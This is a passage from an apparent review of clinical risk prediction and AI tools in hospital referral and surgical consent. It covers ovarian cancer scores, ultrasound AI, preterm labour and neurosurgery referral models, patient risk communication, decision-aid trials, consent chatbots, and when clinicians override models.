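NICE tells hospitals to refer women with an RMI of 250 or more to a specialist team. A Scottish guideline that NICE cited in 2017 uses a score above 200. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) recommends 200 for women past the menopause but also accepts 250. RCOG's *Ovarian cysts in Postmenopausal Women* (2016) reports that raising the threshold from 200 to 250 lowers sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom the score flags) from 78% to 70% and raises specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag) from 87% to 90%. A woman who scores 220 would go to a specialist team under the Scottish rule but stay with her local gynaecologist under NICE's.

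In 2017 NICE found too little evidence to recommend ADNEX for routine use. The 51 studies it had measured how accurately ADNEX and its competitors identified cancer, but none reported how the results affected doctors' decisions. The British Gynaecological Cancer Society included ADNEX in its 2024 guidelines, so British specialists now have two sets of advice. Do and colleagues surveyed 79 of the society's clinicians and found that 80% supported using ADNEX but only 30% followed it or a related model.

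NICE last reviewed its ovarian cancer guideline in April 2026. The main change was to move guidance on the tests GPs do before referring a woman to hospital into a separate guideline on suspected cancer. Gill (2026), a health minister, explained the new rules in a written parliamentary answer, *Ovarian Cancer*. Women aged 40 and over have a CA125 test first, then a scan if the result warrants it. Younger women go straight to a scan because CA125 alone is a poor guide to their risk.

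The new rules also vary the CA125 threshold by age. In the draft published by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the level that should prompt a scan ranged from 24 for women in their sixties to 35 for women in their forties. A change like this alters which women reach hospital, and so the share of women above any later threshold who have cancer. Hospitals will need to recheck ADNEX's calibration once the new rules have been in use for a while.

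### Missed cancers against unneeded referrals

ROCkeTS compared six ovarian cancer scores on the same women at 23 British hospitals. The women had symptoms and either a raised CA125 or an abnormal scan. In most earlier studies, expert examiners did the scans and 16% to 27% of the women had cancer. In ROCkeTS, cancer was much rarer, and most of the scans were done by ordinary NHS sonographers who had taken a short course and passed an exam.

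The main analysis covers 857 premenopausal women who joined the study before June 2018, of whom 49 (5.7%) had ovarian cancer. Doctors continued to use an RMI threshold of 250 to decide on treatment. The researchers calculated the other scores and compared them with what surgeons found, or with the woman's health a year later if she had no operation. The study therefore measured how many women ADNEX would have flagged, but not how doctors would have responded.

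The table applies the results to 1,000 such women, assuming that 60 have ovarian cancer.

| Rule for referral | Cancers missed | Women referred without ovarian cancer |
|---|---|---|
| RMI of 250 or more | 34 | 33 |
| RMI of 200 or more | 31 | 44 |
| ADNEX risk of 10% or more | 7 | 234 |
| ADNEX risk of 3% or more | 4 | 512 |

The current rule misses more than half of the cancers. Lowering the RMI threshold to 200 finds few more, though it adds only about three unneeded referrals for each extra cancer found. Switching to ADNEX at 10% finds 27 more cancers than the current rule and adds about seven unneeded referrals for each one. Lowering the ADNEX threshold from 10% to 3% leads to roughly 100 more unneeded referrals for each further cancer found.

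In net benefit calculations, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unneeded referrals for each cancer found, so seven is within the limit. A 3% threshold means accepting about 32, and 100 is far above that. The figure of 100 is uncertain, though, because the study found only two more cancers at the 3% threshold than at 10% (43 compared with 41). At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 89% (95% confidence interval 76% to 96%).

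ADNEX also underestimated the risk for these women, so a hospital that refers at a predicted risk of 10% is using a somewhat higher threshold than it intends.

An unneeded referral causes anxiety, and any ovarian surgery that follows can affect a woman's chance of having children. About 7% of the women in ROCkeTS were trying to get pregnant. A department might therefore reasonably accept fewer unneeded referrals for each cancer found in premenopausal women than in older women.

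However, more referrals need not mean more operations. Nearly two thirds of the women in the main group had surgery, even though only 42 of the 672 women had an RMI score above 250. Sundar and colleagues explain that guidance advises surgery even for many premenopausal women with low scores, partly because doctors know how many cancers the RMI misses. A low score from a more sensitive test could give doctors enough confidence to leave a cyst alone.

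Sundar and colleagues recommend replacing the RMI with a two-step approach that uses ADNEX at a 10% threshold. The sonographer first looks for masses that look typically benign, which have less than a 1% risk of cancer, and calculates ADNEX only for the rest. In earlier research this approach had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 86%. At that specificity, about 135 of the 940 women without cancer would get a referral instead of 234. An MRI scan for women with a risk between 10% and 50% could spare some of them an operation.

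The RMI performs much better after the menopause than before it, as its formula would suggest. Among postmenopausal women in ROCkeTS, its sensitivity was 83%, compared with 96% for ADNEX. Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-prediction models in postmenopausal patients with symptoms of suspected ovarian cancer*, again recommended ADNEX at a 10% threshold, accepting some loss of specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound models for assessment of ovarian tumors*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that every approach it could compare had a higher specificity before the menopause than after it. A single threshold therefore produces a different balance of missed cancers and false positives in the two groups.

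### ADNEX in two clinics

Do and colleagues studied what happened when doctors acted on ADNEX. Between June 2023 and June 2025, two hospitals in the West Midlands ran clinics where women with suspected ovarian cancer received a consultation, a scan and a treatment plan in one visit. Of the 334 women who attended, 42% went home the same day with no further appointments.

The researchers also calculated each woman's RMI afterwards to see what the older guidelines would have advised. With ADNEX, 55 women had surgery, compared with 117 who would have had it under the RMI rules. The whole difference was in operations by local teams, which treated 32 women instead of 94. Cancer centres would have operated on 23 women under either system, although not the same 23.

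The comparison probably makes ADNEX look better than it is, because it is between real decisions and a strict reading of the old guidelines. Doctors using the RMI would not have operated on every woman with a moderate score, and some women would have refused surgery. The clinics also had enthusiastic leaders and regular checks on scan quality, which other hospitals might not have.

Only four women had invasive ovarian cancer. ADNEX or a related ultrasound rule classified all four as high risk, while the RMI would have left two of them with local teams. A local cancer team still operated on one of those two, so the new rule changed the place of surgery for only one of the four.

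### AI that reads the scan

ADNEX depends on someone measuring the mass and recognising its features. Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025), in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, trained neural networks to classify ultrasound images directly. They used 17,119 images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. For each centre they tested, they trained a separate network using only images from the other centres.

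The test used 2,660 patients whose diagnosis surgery had confirmed. Thirty-three expert examiners and 33 less experienced ones judged the same images.

| Who judged the images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced examiners | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Experts | 82.4% | 82.7% |
| AI | 84.9% | 87.3% |

The AI also scored higher than each of the 66 examiners on the cases that examiner had judged. The score combined sensitivity with the share of cancer diagnoses that were correct. The examiners saw only the images, whereas in clinic they would also know the woman's age, symptoms and blood results. But they were probably more skilled than most people who do these scans.

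Christiansen and colleagues then used the same cases to simulate referrals to experts. Under current practice, a less experienced examiner sends a patient to an expert if the mass looks malignant or the diagnosis is uncertain. In the simulated alternative, an expert decides only when the examiner's judgement differs from the AI's prediction. This reduced referrals to experts by 63%, from 52 to 19 per 100 patients.

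Sensitivity also rose, from 73.8% to 85.8%. In the current system, no expert sees a cancer that an inexperienced examiner confidently calls benign. With the AI as a second reader, such a case reaches an expert whenever the AI classifies it as malignant, which explains much of the gain.

Specificity fell from 87.9% to 85.1%. Among 1,000 patients like those in the test, 408 would have a malignant or borderline tumour. The AI system would miss 58 of these tumours instead of 107, but it would produce 88 false positives instead of 71.

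The AI alone diagnosed about as accurately as the AI, examiner and expert together. This suggests that the human readers added little accuracy, though they would still have to do the scans.

The simulation used old images, and its patients differed from those in ordinary clinics. About 41% of the test patients had a malignant or borderline tumour, while only about 6% of patients in ROCkeTS had ovarian cancer. Experienced examiners had also taken most of the images. A novice may capture a poor view of the mass, and the AI cannot classify any part missing from the image. In a separate group of 233 women whose doctors had monitored their masses without treating them, the AI correctly classified 92.7% as benign, which suggests that it would not produce more false alarms than clinics could handle.

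The 63% figure also refers to second opinions on a scan. The study did not simulate which women would go to a cancer centre for surgery.

### An accurate app that changed little

Maternity units have a similar problem when a woman arrives with contractions weeks too early. Most of these women do not give birth within a week, but a woman whose labour has started needs steroid injections to prepare the baby's lungs, and perhaps a transfer to a hospital that can care for very premature babies. Watson, Carlisle and colleagues (2019) point out in *EQUIPTT* that transferring women just in case fills the cots in these hospitals, so other babies have to be moved after birth, which is more dangerous than moving them before birth.

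The QUiPP app estimates the chance that a woman will give birth within one, two or four weeks. A doctor or midwife enters the stage of pregnancy and any earlier premature births or late miscarriages. They also enter the length of the cervix, the level of fetal fibronectin (a protein in vaginal fluid that rises before labour), or both.

EQUIPTT, a cluster-randomised trial, assigned whole hospitals rather than individual women to use the QUiPP app or not. *Evaluating the use of the QUiPP app and its impact* (Watson, Carlisle and colleagues, 2021) reports on 1,872 women with symptoms of early labour at 13 maternity units in the south and east of England. Six units used the app, with advice to admit, treat or transfer a woman whose predicted risk of giving birth within seven days was above 5%. The other seven continued with their usual care.

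The researchers counted care as unnecessary if a unit admitted or transferred a woman who did not give birth within a week. They also counted the opposite mistakes, such as sending home a woman who gave birth within a week. The rate of these poor decisions was 11.3% at units with the app and 11.5% at the others. The odds ratio was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.42), so the app could have reduced the odds of a poor decision by 34% or increased them by 42%.

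The app predicted birth within seven days well, with an AUROC of 0.90, so poor prediction was not the reason. But fibronectin alone had the same AUROC, and many of the units without the app already used that test. The researchers had expected about 25% of women in those units to have an unnecessary admission, but only 10.8% did. The two units most active in research were both in the group without the app, which probably made usual care look better than it is elsewhere.

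Staff also used the app inconsistently. At the units that had it, 27% of women had at least one visit where staff didn't calculate their risk. Watson and colleagues estimated that if clinicians had always calculated the risk and followed the 5% threshold, the rate of unnecessary admissions and discharges would have been 7.4% per visit, compared with 9.9% at the units without the app. That difference could still be due to chance. Some of the women whom staff admitted against the app's advice had other problems that worried the doctor, so following the app every time would not always have been better care.

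The trial's measure of success also conflicted with its 5% threshold. If 100 women each have a 6% risk, staff following the rule will admit all of them, and about 94 will not give birth that week. Those 94 admissions would count as unnecessary in the trial, even though staff had followed the rule. An app with this threshold can reduce such admissions only by identifying women below 5% whom doctors would otherwise have admitted.

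EQUIPTT was partly intended to study transfers, but it provides very little evidence about them. Only five women had an unnecessary transfer or attempted transfer before birth, two at units with the app and three at units without it. Two babies were moved to another hospital within a day of birth, both from units without the app.

### Predicting what specialists will accept

A chronic subdural haematoma is blood that collects slowly between the brain and the skull, most often in older people. Local hospitals refer many patients with this condition to neurosurgeons, who decline most of them. ANCHOR, a neural network, uses seven facts about the patient to predict whether the neurosurgeons will accept the referral.

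In *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of ANCHOR*, Biswas, MacArthur and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 1,713 past referrals to a centre that had not supplied its training data. The neurosurgeons had accepted 505 of them (29.5%). ANCHOR predicted the decision correctly in 92% of cases, with an AUROC of 0.90. It correctly predicted about 419 of the acceptances and missed 86 (a sensitivity of 83%), and it wrongly predicted acceptance for about 46 of the other referrals (a specificity of 96%).

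As with the chatbots and cancer teams, agreement with clinicians' decisions is a weak test. If a centre has been too reluctant to operate on frail patients, a model trained on its decisions will repeat the mistake and still look accurate. A better test would compare ANCHOR's predictions with patients' outcomes with and without surgery.

The danger depends on how a local hospital uses the prediction. A doctor could start arranging transport early when acceptance is likely, and a wrong prediction would do little harm. But if doctors stopped referring patients whom ANCHOR predicted the surgeons would refuse, about one in six patients whom the surgeons would have accepted would never be referred. Doctors would also miss the useful advice that surgeons may give even when they refuse a patient, such as when to repeat a scan.

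Neurologists often fail to refer epilepsy patients whom surgery could help. Researchers at Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained a program on the clinic notes of children who had had epilepsy surgery and children whose seizures had stopped without it. The program then searched the notes of children due to see a neurologist for wording similar to that in the surgery patients' notes.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial among children whom the program had identified as possible candidates. Neurologists received an alert for about 200 of the children and no alert for about 100 others. They referred roughly 10% of the alert group for a surgical assessment, compared with 3% of the other group. Nine children in the alert group had surgery, and none in the other group did. The numbers are too small to measure the benefit precisely, but the alerts probably changed decisions. Neurologists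 still did not refer most of the children flagged to them, so they were not following the program automatically.

The epilepsy program also learned from past decisions, but it searches among patients whom nobody has referred. A false alarm leads at most to an assessment by specialists, who can decide against surgery. A wrong refusal based on ANCHOR's prediction would not be followed by a specialist assessment that could correct it.

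### Sending low-risk patients to smaller hospitals

Referral can also run from large hospitals to smaller ones. Surgical hubs do only planned operations, such as hip and knee replacements, and emergency patients cannot take their beds. This lets them treat more patients, but many hubs have no intensive care unit. A patient who becomes seriously ill at one of these needs an emergency transfer, so hubs try to select people who are unlikely to have complications.

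One model for choosing which patients can be treated at a hub uses 26 facts about each patient, including blood test results and other illnesses. Its developers tested it on the records of 445 people who had a hip or knee replacement at two NHS organisations. They treated a predicted risk of complications below 6% as low enough for a hub.

| Model's label | Patients | Had a complication |
|---|---|---|
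| Low risk | 253 | 11 (4%) |
| Moderate or high risk | 192 | 26 (14%) |

The model flagged 26 of the 37 patients who had complications, a sensitivity of 70%. Its negative predictive value, the share of patients labelled low-risk who had no complication, was 96%, only slightly above the 92% of all 445 patients who had none. Using the model would reduce the complication rate at the hub from about 8% to 4%, but would exclude 166 people unnecessarily.

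Consultant anaesthetists did about as well as the model. Among the 143 patients both assessed, each had a sensitivity of 70%, and the negative predictive value was 97% for the consultants and 96% for the model. The strongest argument for the model is therefore that it could save consultants' time, which matters when waiting lists are long.

The definition of a complication was also too broad, because it included longer stays than expected and difficulty passing urine, which a hub can usually manage. Managers need to know which patients might require intensive care, and a model that predicted only that might let many more people use the hub safely.

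Small rural hospitals can also take patients who need a bed but no specialist. *The Right Patient, The Right Place*, an article from the Wisconsin Hospital Association, describes a model for identifying such patients in a large hospital's emergency department. Its developers trained it on nearly 40,000 past visits, about 30% of which had ended in a transfer to a small hospital. The model had an AUROC of 0.93. Doctors at several pilot sites now use it.

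Early in the pilot, the model flagged some patients who were well enough to go home within hours. They probably resembled patients whom doctors had transferred in the past, since both groups were stable and needed no specialist care. The developers are adding the urgency score that nurses assign on arrival so that the model can distinguish the two groups. WHA reports that the model reduces the time spent reading records but gives no figures on how patients fared after transfer. A high AUROC for predicting past transfers does not measure whether those transfers were safe.

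When hospitals refer patients with ovarian masses by predicted risk, a missed high-risk patient stays at a hospital with fewer specialists, and a false alarm uses up an appointment at a cancer centre. When a hub instead sends low-risk patients to rural hospitals, a missed high-risk patient travels away from intensive care, and a false alarm keeps someone in a crowded hospital unnecessarily. A department sending patients out should therefore set the threshold by how quickly the smaller hospital could get a deteriorating patient back.

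### How stroke differs

The best-known use of AI in hospital transfers is stroke software that examines a brain scan for a large blocked artery and alerts specialists within minutes if it finds one. It detects an existing blockage rather than predicting risk. Fast alerts matter because only some hospitals can remove the clot, and brain tissue dies while the patient waits.

Studies have linked this software to faster transfers, but many were before-and-after comparisons, which have the same weakness as the AID-SURG results. A specialist who receives a stroke alert can open the scan and see whether the artery is blocked, whereas nobody can check whether a 12% risk of ovarian cancer is correct for an individual woman. The next step is also clearer for stroke than for the other referral decisions, because a patient with a suitable blockage needs the clot removed as soon as possible.

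## Explaining a prediction to the patient

General Medical Council guidance requires British doctors to tell patients about all material risks and the reasonable alternatives before they consent to treatment, as Cornaglia, Iaria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Information and Surgery Decisions*.

### The steps of the conversation

The 80-year-old man whose tumour is gradually blocking his bowel has a 12% risk of dying within a year if he has surgery and a 30% risk if he doesn't. His surgeon could explain this in five steps.

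1. Ask what he wants to know. He may worry less about dying than about losing his independence or living with a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. If the model doesn't predict what he cares about, the surgeon should say so and offer an opinion instead.
2. Name the outcome and the period, which here are death from any cause and one year.
3. Give the risk with surgery and without it, for the same outcome and period.
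4. Explain the uncertainty. Nobody knows whether he will be one of the 12 in 100 who die. The 12 is also only an estimate, and another good model might give 9 or 16.
5. Say what could lower the risk, such as better nutrition or a smaller operation.

The surgeon can then ask the patient to explain the choice in their own words, a method called teach-back. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* cites a systematic review that included three programmes combining discussion with teach-back or a short test. All three improved patients' understanding.

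### One prediction, said badly and said well

A surgeon in a hurry might tell the man:

"The computer puts your risk at 12%, which is high, but most people sail through."

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that his risk is 12% but that he should "sail through" the operation. The patient cannot tell what the 12% refers to or how long it covers. The risk sounds high because the surgeon has not mentioned the 30% risk without surgery. "Sail through" is also wrong, because many of the patients who survive the year after surgery will have had complications.

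A better version takes about a minute:

"Of 100 patients like you who have this operation, about 12 die within a year and 88 survive. Without the operation, about 30 die and 70 survive. The first month is more dangerous if we operate, with about 8 in 100 dying, compared with 3 if we don't. These figures come from a computer model based on the records of past patients, and they could be wrong. But even if the 12 were really 20, you would still be safer over the year with the operation. The model doesn't take into account that you walk to the shops every day, which makes me a little more hopeful. A dietitian can help you build up your strength first, but I wouldn't wait longer than two weeks, because your bowel could block."

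The phrase "12 in 100 patients like you" can still mislead a patient, because the other patients are like him only in the facts the model uses. If he is unusual in some other way that affects his risk, the surgeon should tell him.

### Percentages, frequencies, pictures and ranges

"12%" and "12 in 100" mean the same thing, and experiments disagree about which is easier to understand. Frequencies help most when people have to combine several probabilities, such as when working out what a positive test result means. For a single surgical risk, it probably matters more to use the same denominator each time. "1 in 8" and "1 in 12" are hard to compare, and some people think 1 in 12 is the bigger risk. "12 in 100" and "8 in 100" are easier to compare.

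Relative risks, such as "twice the average", are more likely to mislead. Cornaglia and colleagues asked 1,877 British residents aged 50 or over to imagine being Sam, a 76-year-old with heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease who was considering a hip replacement. Everyone read the standard NHS description of the risks. About half, chosen at random, also saw the average patient's risk of three outcomes and how much higher each was for someone like Sam. They all then estimated how many of 100 patients like Sam would have each outcome.

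| Outcome | Average error with the standard description | Average error with the extra figures |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hospital stay than average | 10 points too low | 4 points too low |
| Readmission within six months | 4 points too high | 12 points too high |
| Death within 90 days | 4 points too high | 5 points too high |

The extra figures raised every estimate, including the two that were already too high. Participants had to work out Sam's risk from the average and the relative increase, because the researchers did not show them Sam's actual risks, which they had calculated, until after they had chosen a treatment. Stating those risks directly would probably have worked better, but the experiment did not test whether doing so made estimates more accurate.

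The choice of treatments mattered more than the risk figures. All participants could choose surgery or care from a GP, but only some could choose physiotherapy. Cornaglia and colleagues estimated how much worse off people were than if they had known the true risks and had all three options. About four fifths of the loss came from leaving out physiotherapy, and the rest from mistaken beliefs about risk. The participants were imagining an illness, and 86% were women, so the exact split may not apply in a clinic. But a surgeon who is short of time may do more good by describing the alternative to surgery than by giving a more precise risk.

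A common way to show risk is an icon array, a grid of 100 small figures. For a 12% risk of death, 12 figures are coloured in, so the patient sees the 88 who survive as clearly as the 12 who die. A second grid beside it can show the 30 who would die without surgery. Icon arrays don't work for a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would need ten grids. A logarithmic scale can fit both 0.1% and 10% on one chart, but patients may not realise that each step means ten times the risk.

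A range such as "9 to 16 in 100" shows that the estimate is uncertain, but it can worry patients, and some may think it describes their own best and worst cases. Explaining whether the uncertainty could change the decision is often more useful, as the surgeon did by supposing that the 12 was really 20. *Shared Decision Making in the Treatment of Rectal Cancer* mentions another approach, best case/worst case, in which the surgeon describes how each treatment might turn out if things go well or badly. This may suit an emergency, when there is little time to discuss numbers.

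The rectal cancer review also cites a 2017 Cochrane review, which found that people who used decision aids knew more about their options and judged risks more accurately. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options and their likely results. But according to the review of AI in shared decision-making, researchers still need to compare numbers, pictures, stories and conversation as ways of explaining a personalised surgical risk.

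### What surgeons tell patients

Panton, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 surgeons at two American teaching hospitals for *How surgeons use risk calculators and non-clinical factors for informed consent*. About half used risk calculators regularly. Four used general ones, such as the ACS calculator, for high-risk patients, mainly to convey that complications were a real possibility and that other treatments were worth considering. They put less weight on the percentage for each complication.

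The surgeons chose to mention complications that were common, even if minor, and those that were "serious even if they're rare". Before a routine prostate operation, a surgeon might leave out heart attacks but talk about incontinence and erectile dysfunction. Patients have to live with these effects for years, but general calculators don't predict them.

Three surgeons quoted their own results, which they thought more accurate for their patients than national figures. This is reasonable for a surgeon who has done the operation many hundreds of times. But a surgeon with no deaths in 40 operations could still have a true death rate as high as 7%.

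One surgeon valued a hernia calculator that showed patients how much they could lower their risk by preparing for surgery. This can motivate patients, but it may overstate the benefit, because a factor that predicts risk does not always cause it. For example, a patient who stops smoking a month before surgery may benefit less than the calculator predicts.

Most of the surgeons doubted that patients wanted exact figures. One said that patients simply ask "am I going to die?" and that the answer is no. That answer is fair if the risk is 1 in 1,000, but it would mislead the man with an 8% risk of dying in the first month.

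Surgeons may also misjudge what patients want. Twelve of the 13 surgeons struggled to tell how much a patient had understood. When Panton and colleagues showed the surgeons a prototype that displayed personal risks as pictures, many questioned whether patients needed so much detail. The same group had earlier shown the prototype to 20 patients, who all said it improved their knowledge of the risks and made them more comfortable with the decision. People who volunteer to test such a tool may like numbers more than most patients do, so surgeons should ask each patient how much detail they want.

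### SURPAS in the clinic

SURPAS (the Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System), developed at the University of Colorado, works inside the hospital's record system and needs only eight facts about the patient and the operation. It prints a sheet that compares the patient's risks with those of the average patient having the same operation.

Before introducing a risk prediction tool, Lambert-Kerzner, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of attitudes towards future implementation*, held focus groups with former surgical patients and with staff. All the patients liked the idea of a printed sheet of their risks, and some had suffered complications that nobody had warned them about. Some staff feared that patients with a high predicted risk would go to another surgeon, or that insurers would challenge the operation. They also worried about legal trouble if a patient with a low predicted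 risk had a complication.

*The value of the "Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System" (SURPAS)* (Bronsert, Lambert-Kerzner and colleagues, 2020) reports a later test of the system with 197 patients and nine providers (seven surgeons and two nurse practitioners).

| Survey answer | Patients | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| The sheet was helpful or very helpful | 93% | 60% |
| The risk was lower than expected | 26% | 14% |
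| The risk was higher than expected | 13% | 19% |
| Seeing the risk affected the decision about surgery | 16% | 1.5% |

Patients found the sheet helpful whatever their risk, while providers found it helpful mainly for high-risk patients. The patient's risk of a complication was typically 1.6% when providers rated the sheet "not helpful" and 11.9% when they rated it "very helpful".

The difference makes sense, because a surgeon learns little from a low figure for an obviously healthy patient, but the patient may not know that the operation is safe. One patient arrived worried and felt better after seeing "the percentages and how low they are". If surgeons gave out the sheet only when they found it useful themselves, many patients it could reassure would never see it.

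The pilot provides less evidence about how patients respond to bad news, because half of them had a predicted risk of death of 0.1% or less. It also had no comparison group. Nearly all the patients who discussed their risks said they understood them very or quite well, but nobody tested their understanding.

Patients' own reports can also depend on how the operation turned out. *Patient perspective on pre-operative communication* surveyed people after major bowel or oesophageal cancer surgery, and most felt the risks had been adequately explained. Those who had stayed in hospital longer were slightly less sure about their decision, perhaps because more of them had had complications.

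### Trials of personalised predictions

The best-known randomised trial, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), tested Joint Insights, a program for people considering a knee replacement, on 129 patients at a clinic in Austin, Texas. All the patients received educational material about arthritis and its treatments. One group also answered questions about their preferences, such as how much surgical risk they would accept. The surgeon then went through a report with them that showed their personal chances of improvement and of complications.

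A second trial at the same centre, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025), followed 201 patients for longer.

| Result | 2021: program | 2021: education only | 2025: program | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality score (out of 100) | 69 | 49 | 84 | 71 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
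| Average consultation | 27 minutes | 25 minutes | 24 minutes | 23 minutes |

The program improved the decision quality score in both trials without making consultations much longer. But the score measures whether patients remember discussing their options, hearing the reasons for and against surgery, and being asked what they wanted. A surgeon who goes through a report with a patient will cover much of this. The surgeons also knew which patients had used the program, and two of the researchers had helped develop it. Because the same patients received both the preference questions and the prediction, neither trial shows how much the prediction contributed.

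In 2025, patients who used the program also regretted their decision less after six to nine months, scoring 18 out of 100 for regret compared with 27. More of them received the treatment they had wanted (91% compared with 76%).

Their knee scores were also about 22 points better on a 100-point scale. This difference is hard to explain, because only about ten more patients in every 100 had a knee replacement. Even if each operation added 40 points, that would raise the average by only four. The gap at three months was small, and the 2021 trial had found a gain of only five points. Until another clinic repeats the result, it is weak evidence that a better conversation improves patients' knees.

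Neither trial showed a clear effect on the choice of treatment. Across both, 41 of the 170 patients who used the program had a knee replacement, compared with 22 of the 160 who did not use it. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 50 times, so the program may have led more people to have surgery. Insurance could explain part of the gap, because more of the program's users in 2021 had commercial cover (36% compared with 15%). The report predicted the results of surgery but not of physiotherapy or weight loss, which may have made surgery look like the better-supported choice.

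*Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* (Zhou, Patten and colleagues, 2024) reports an Australian trial that tested showing patients a prediction without a consultation. The 211 participants entered their details on a website, and about half then saw a score from 1 to 10 for how likely a knee replacement was to improve their quality of life.

Six months later, the two groups did not differ clearly in their willingness to have surgery, after adjustment for a difference at the start. But only 10% of the people who had seen a score were unsure which treatment they wanted, compared with 25% of those who had not. More of the people who had seen a score preferred to avoid surgery (46% compared with 25%), though after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Few people received a high score, which may explain why any shift was away from surgery,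 the opposite of the result in the Texas trials.

Jayakumar and colleagues describe mixed results from two trials by another team that also gave knee patients individual predictions. One found better decisions, mainly because patients knew more, and the other found no clear improvement in regret or satisfaction.

Giving the prediction only to the doctor may have no effect. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, doctors could open a record page showing the risk that the kidney would fail within a year. The model ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Yet 39% of the patients whose doctors could see the prediction recalled discussing what to do if the kidney failed, compared with 40% of the others. All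 but one of the doctors who answered a survey had used the score in at most 30% of visits. In the Texas trials, by contrast, the patient and the surgeon both had the report in front of them.

### What patients say about AI

Patients generally accept risk models if a surgeon remains in charge. In *Patient perspectives on AI-based decision support in surgery*, Ploem, Haitjema and colleagues (2025) used focus groups and interviews to ask 19 people who had had bowel surgery about models that predict, during the operation, whether a new join in the bowel will leak. Participants liked the idea, but their trust depended mainly on the surgeon, and they wanted the surgeon to be able to override the model and to document the decision openly.

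Patients also wanted surgeons to discuss how a join or a stoma would affect their quality of life. A model that predicts leaks during surgery does so while the patient is asleep, so that discussion has to come beforehand. One patient might accept a 15% risk of a leak to avoid a stoma, while another would not accept 5%. A surgeon who knows the patient's preference can use the prediction to make the choice the patient would have wanted.

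In *Patients' Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, 20 people who had had a knee replacement thought personal risk figures could help patients form realistic expectations and prepare questions for the surgeon. They wanted a clinician involved because AI lacks empathy, and they wanted to decide whether to use AI at all. In *Entering the AI Era in Surgery* (Guccione, Ismail and Riedel, 2025), 15 patients and members of the public in focus groups at a Melbourne cancer hospital also put autonomy and consent first. They were unsure how the hospital's proposed risk calculator would work in practice, so some of their views may change once they see one in use.

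### Telling patients that a model was used

The review of AI in shared decision-making recommends telling patients, in plain language, about any AI that estimates their personal risk, ranks their treatments or answers their questions. Under its recommendations, hospitals would not need to tell each patient about software that only corrected the grammar of a leaflet. Legal analyses from the United States, Britain and Germany suggest that existing consent law can cover AI through ideas such as material risk.

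It makes more sense for surgeons to tell patients about any model whose estimate affects the advice than to mention only those that count as AI. If surgeons had to mention only AI, patients would have started hearing about the ACS calculator when it apparently switched to machine learning, even though its part in the decision had not changed.

A surgeon needs only a sentence or two to explain a prediction to the patient. The surgeon can say that a program compared the patient with past patients, mention what it left out, and make clear that the recommendation is the surgeon's own. The patient may then mention something missing from the record, such as cancer treatment at another hospital.

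Some patients will ask the surgeon not to use the model. In clinic, the surgeon can easily give a personal estimate instead. But surgeons tend to overestimate the risk of death, so they should tell the patient that their own estimate may be less accurate. Opting out is harder if the hospital uses a model to sort its waiting list before anyone meets the patient. Hospitals that do this would need to tell patients about the model when they join the list.

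### Chatbots for explanation and consent

Language models can make consent forms easier to read. In one study that the review describes, GPT-4 rewrote forms from 15 American medical centres and lowered their typical reading level from a university student's to a 14-year-old's. In another, ChatGPT-3.5 described the risks, benefits and alternatives of six operations more completely and accurately than surgeons' documents did.

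Simpler wording can remove information that patients need. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a language model shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower than those in the originals. Newer models are far more capable and may make fewer such mistakes, but a hospital should still check that the model has not replaced "12 in 100 within a year" with "a small risk".

The review recommends that a chatbot only explain estimates from a tested risk model, never produce its own. Under the review's sample instructions, the chatbot must use only the approved leaflet, keep every number and time period, and refer the patient to the surgical team if information is missing. Nobody has shown that these instructions work reliably in practice, so a clinician still has to check what the chatbot writes.

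Patients may also be less satisfied with a chatbot even when its explanation is good. In a randomised British study, people read about a consent conversation. Of those told that it involved AI, 87.6% judged the consent valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it. More than 93% were satisfied when told that a junior doctor or a surgeon had held the conversation. The wording was identical, so better writing would not close the gap.

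Older interactive tools, such as videos with questions, have stronger evidence than language models. In the systematic review that also covered teach-back, 11 of 13 such tools improved patients' understanding. Studies of language models have mostly assessed documents or simulated conversations, and have not shown that real patients understand more or make better decisions.

Chatbots could be especially useful for patients who don't speak the surgeon's language. An official in the SURPAS study said that people living around the hospital spoke 120 languages. A chatbot could draft an explanation in many of them for patients to read at home with their families. The consent conversation still needs a professional interpreter, because a surgeon who doesn't know the language cannot tell whether the translation is right or whether the patient has understood it.

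## Overriding the model, relying on it too much, and who is responsible

Patients in Ploem and colleagues' study wanted surgeons to be able to override a model, or act differently from what its output suggests. Surgeons can err through over-reliance, which is following a model when the available evidence should have led them to reject it, or through under-use, which is ignoring a model that is right.

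### When to override

A surgeon can override a model only if the hospital has decided how surgeons should act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital's rule is to send every patient with a predicted risk of death of 5% or more to critical care after surgery. A surgeon who sends a patient with a 7% risk to the ward has overridden the model. Without such a rule, nobody can tell afterwards whether the surgeon disagreed with the prediction or never looked at it.

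Three kinds of reason can justify an override:

- The model lacks an important fact. The ACS calculator has no field for a severely narrowed heart valve, for example, which makes an anaesthetic more dangerous.
- An input is wrong. The record may say that a patient lives independently when she moved to a nursing home last month. The surgeon should correct the entry and run the model again, because the new estimate may settle the disagreement.
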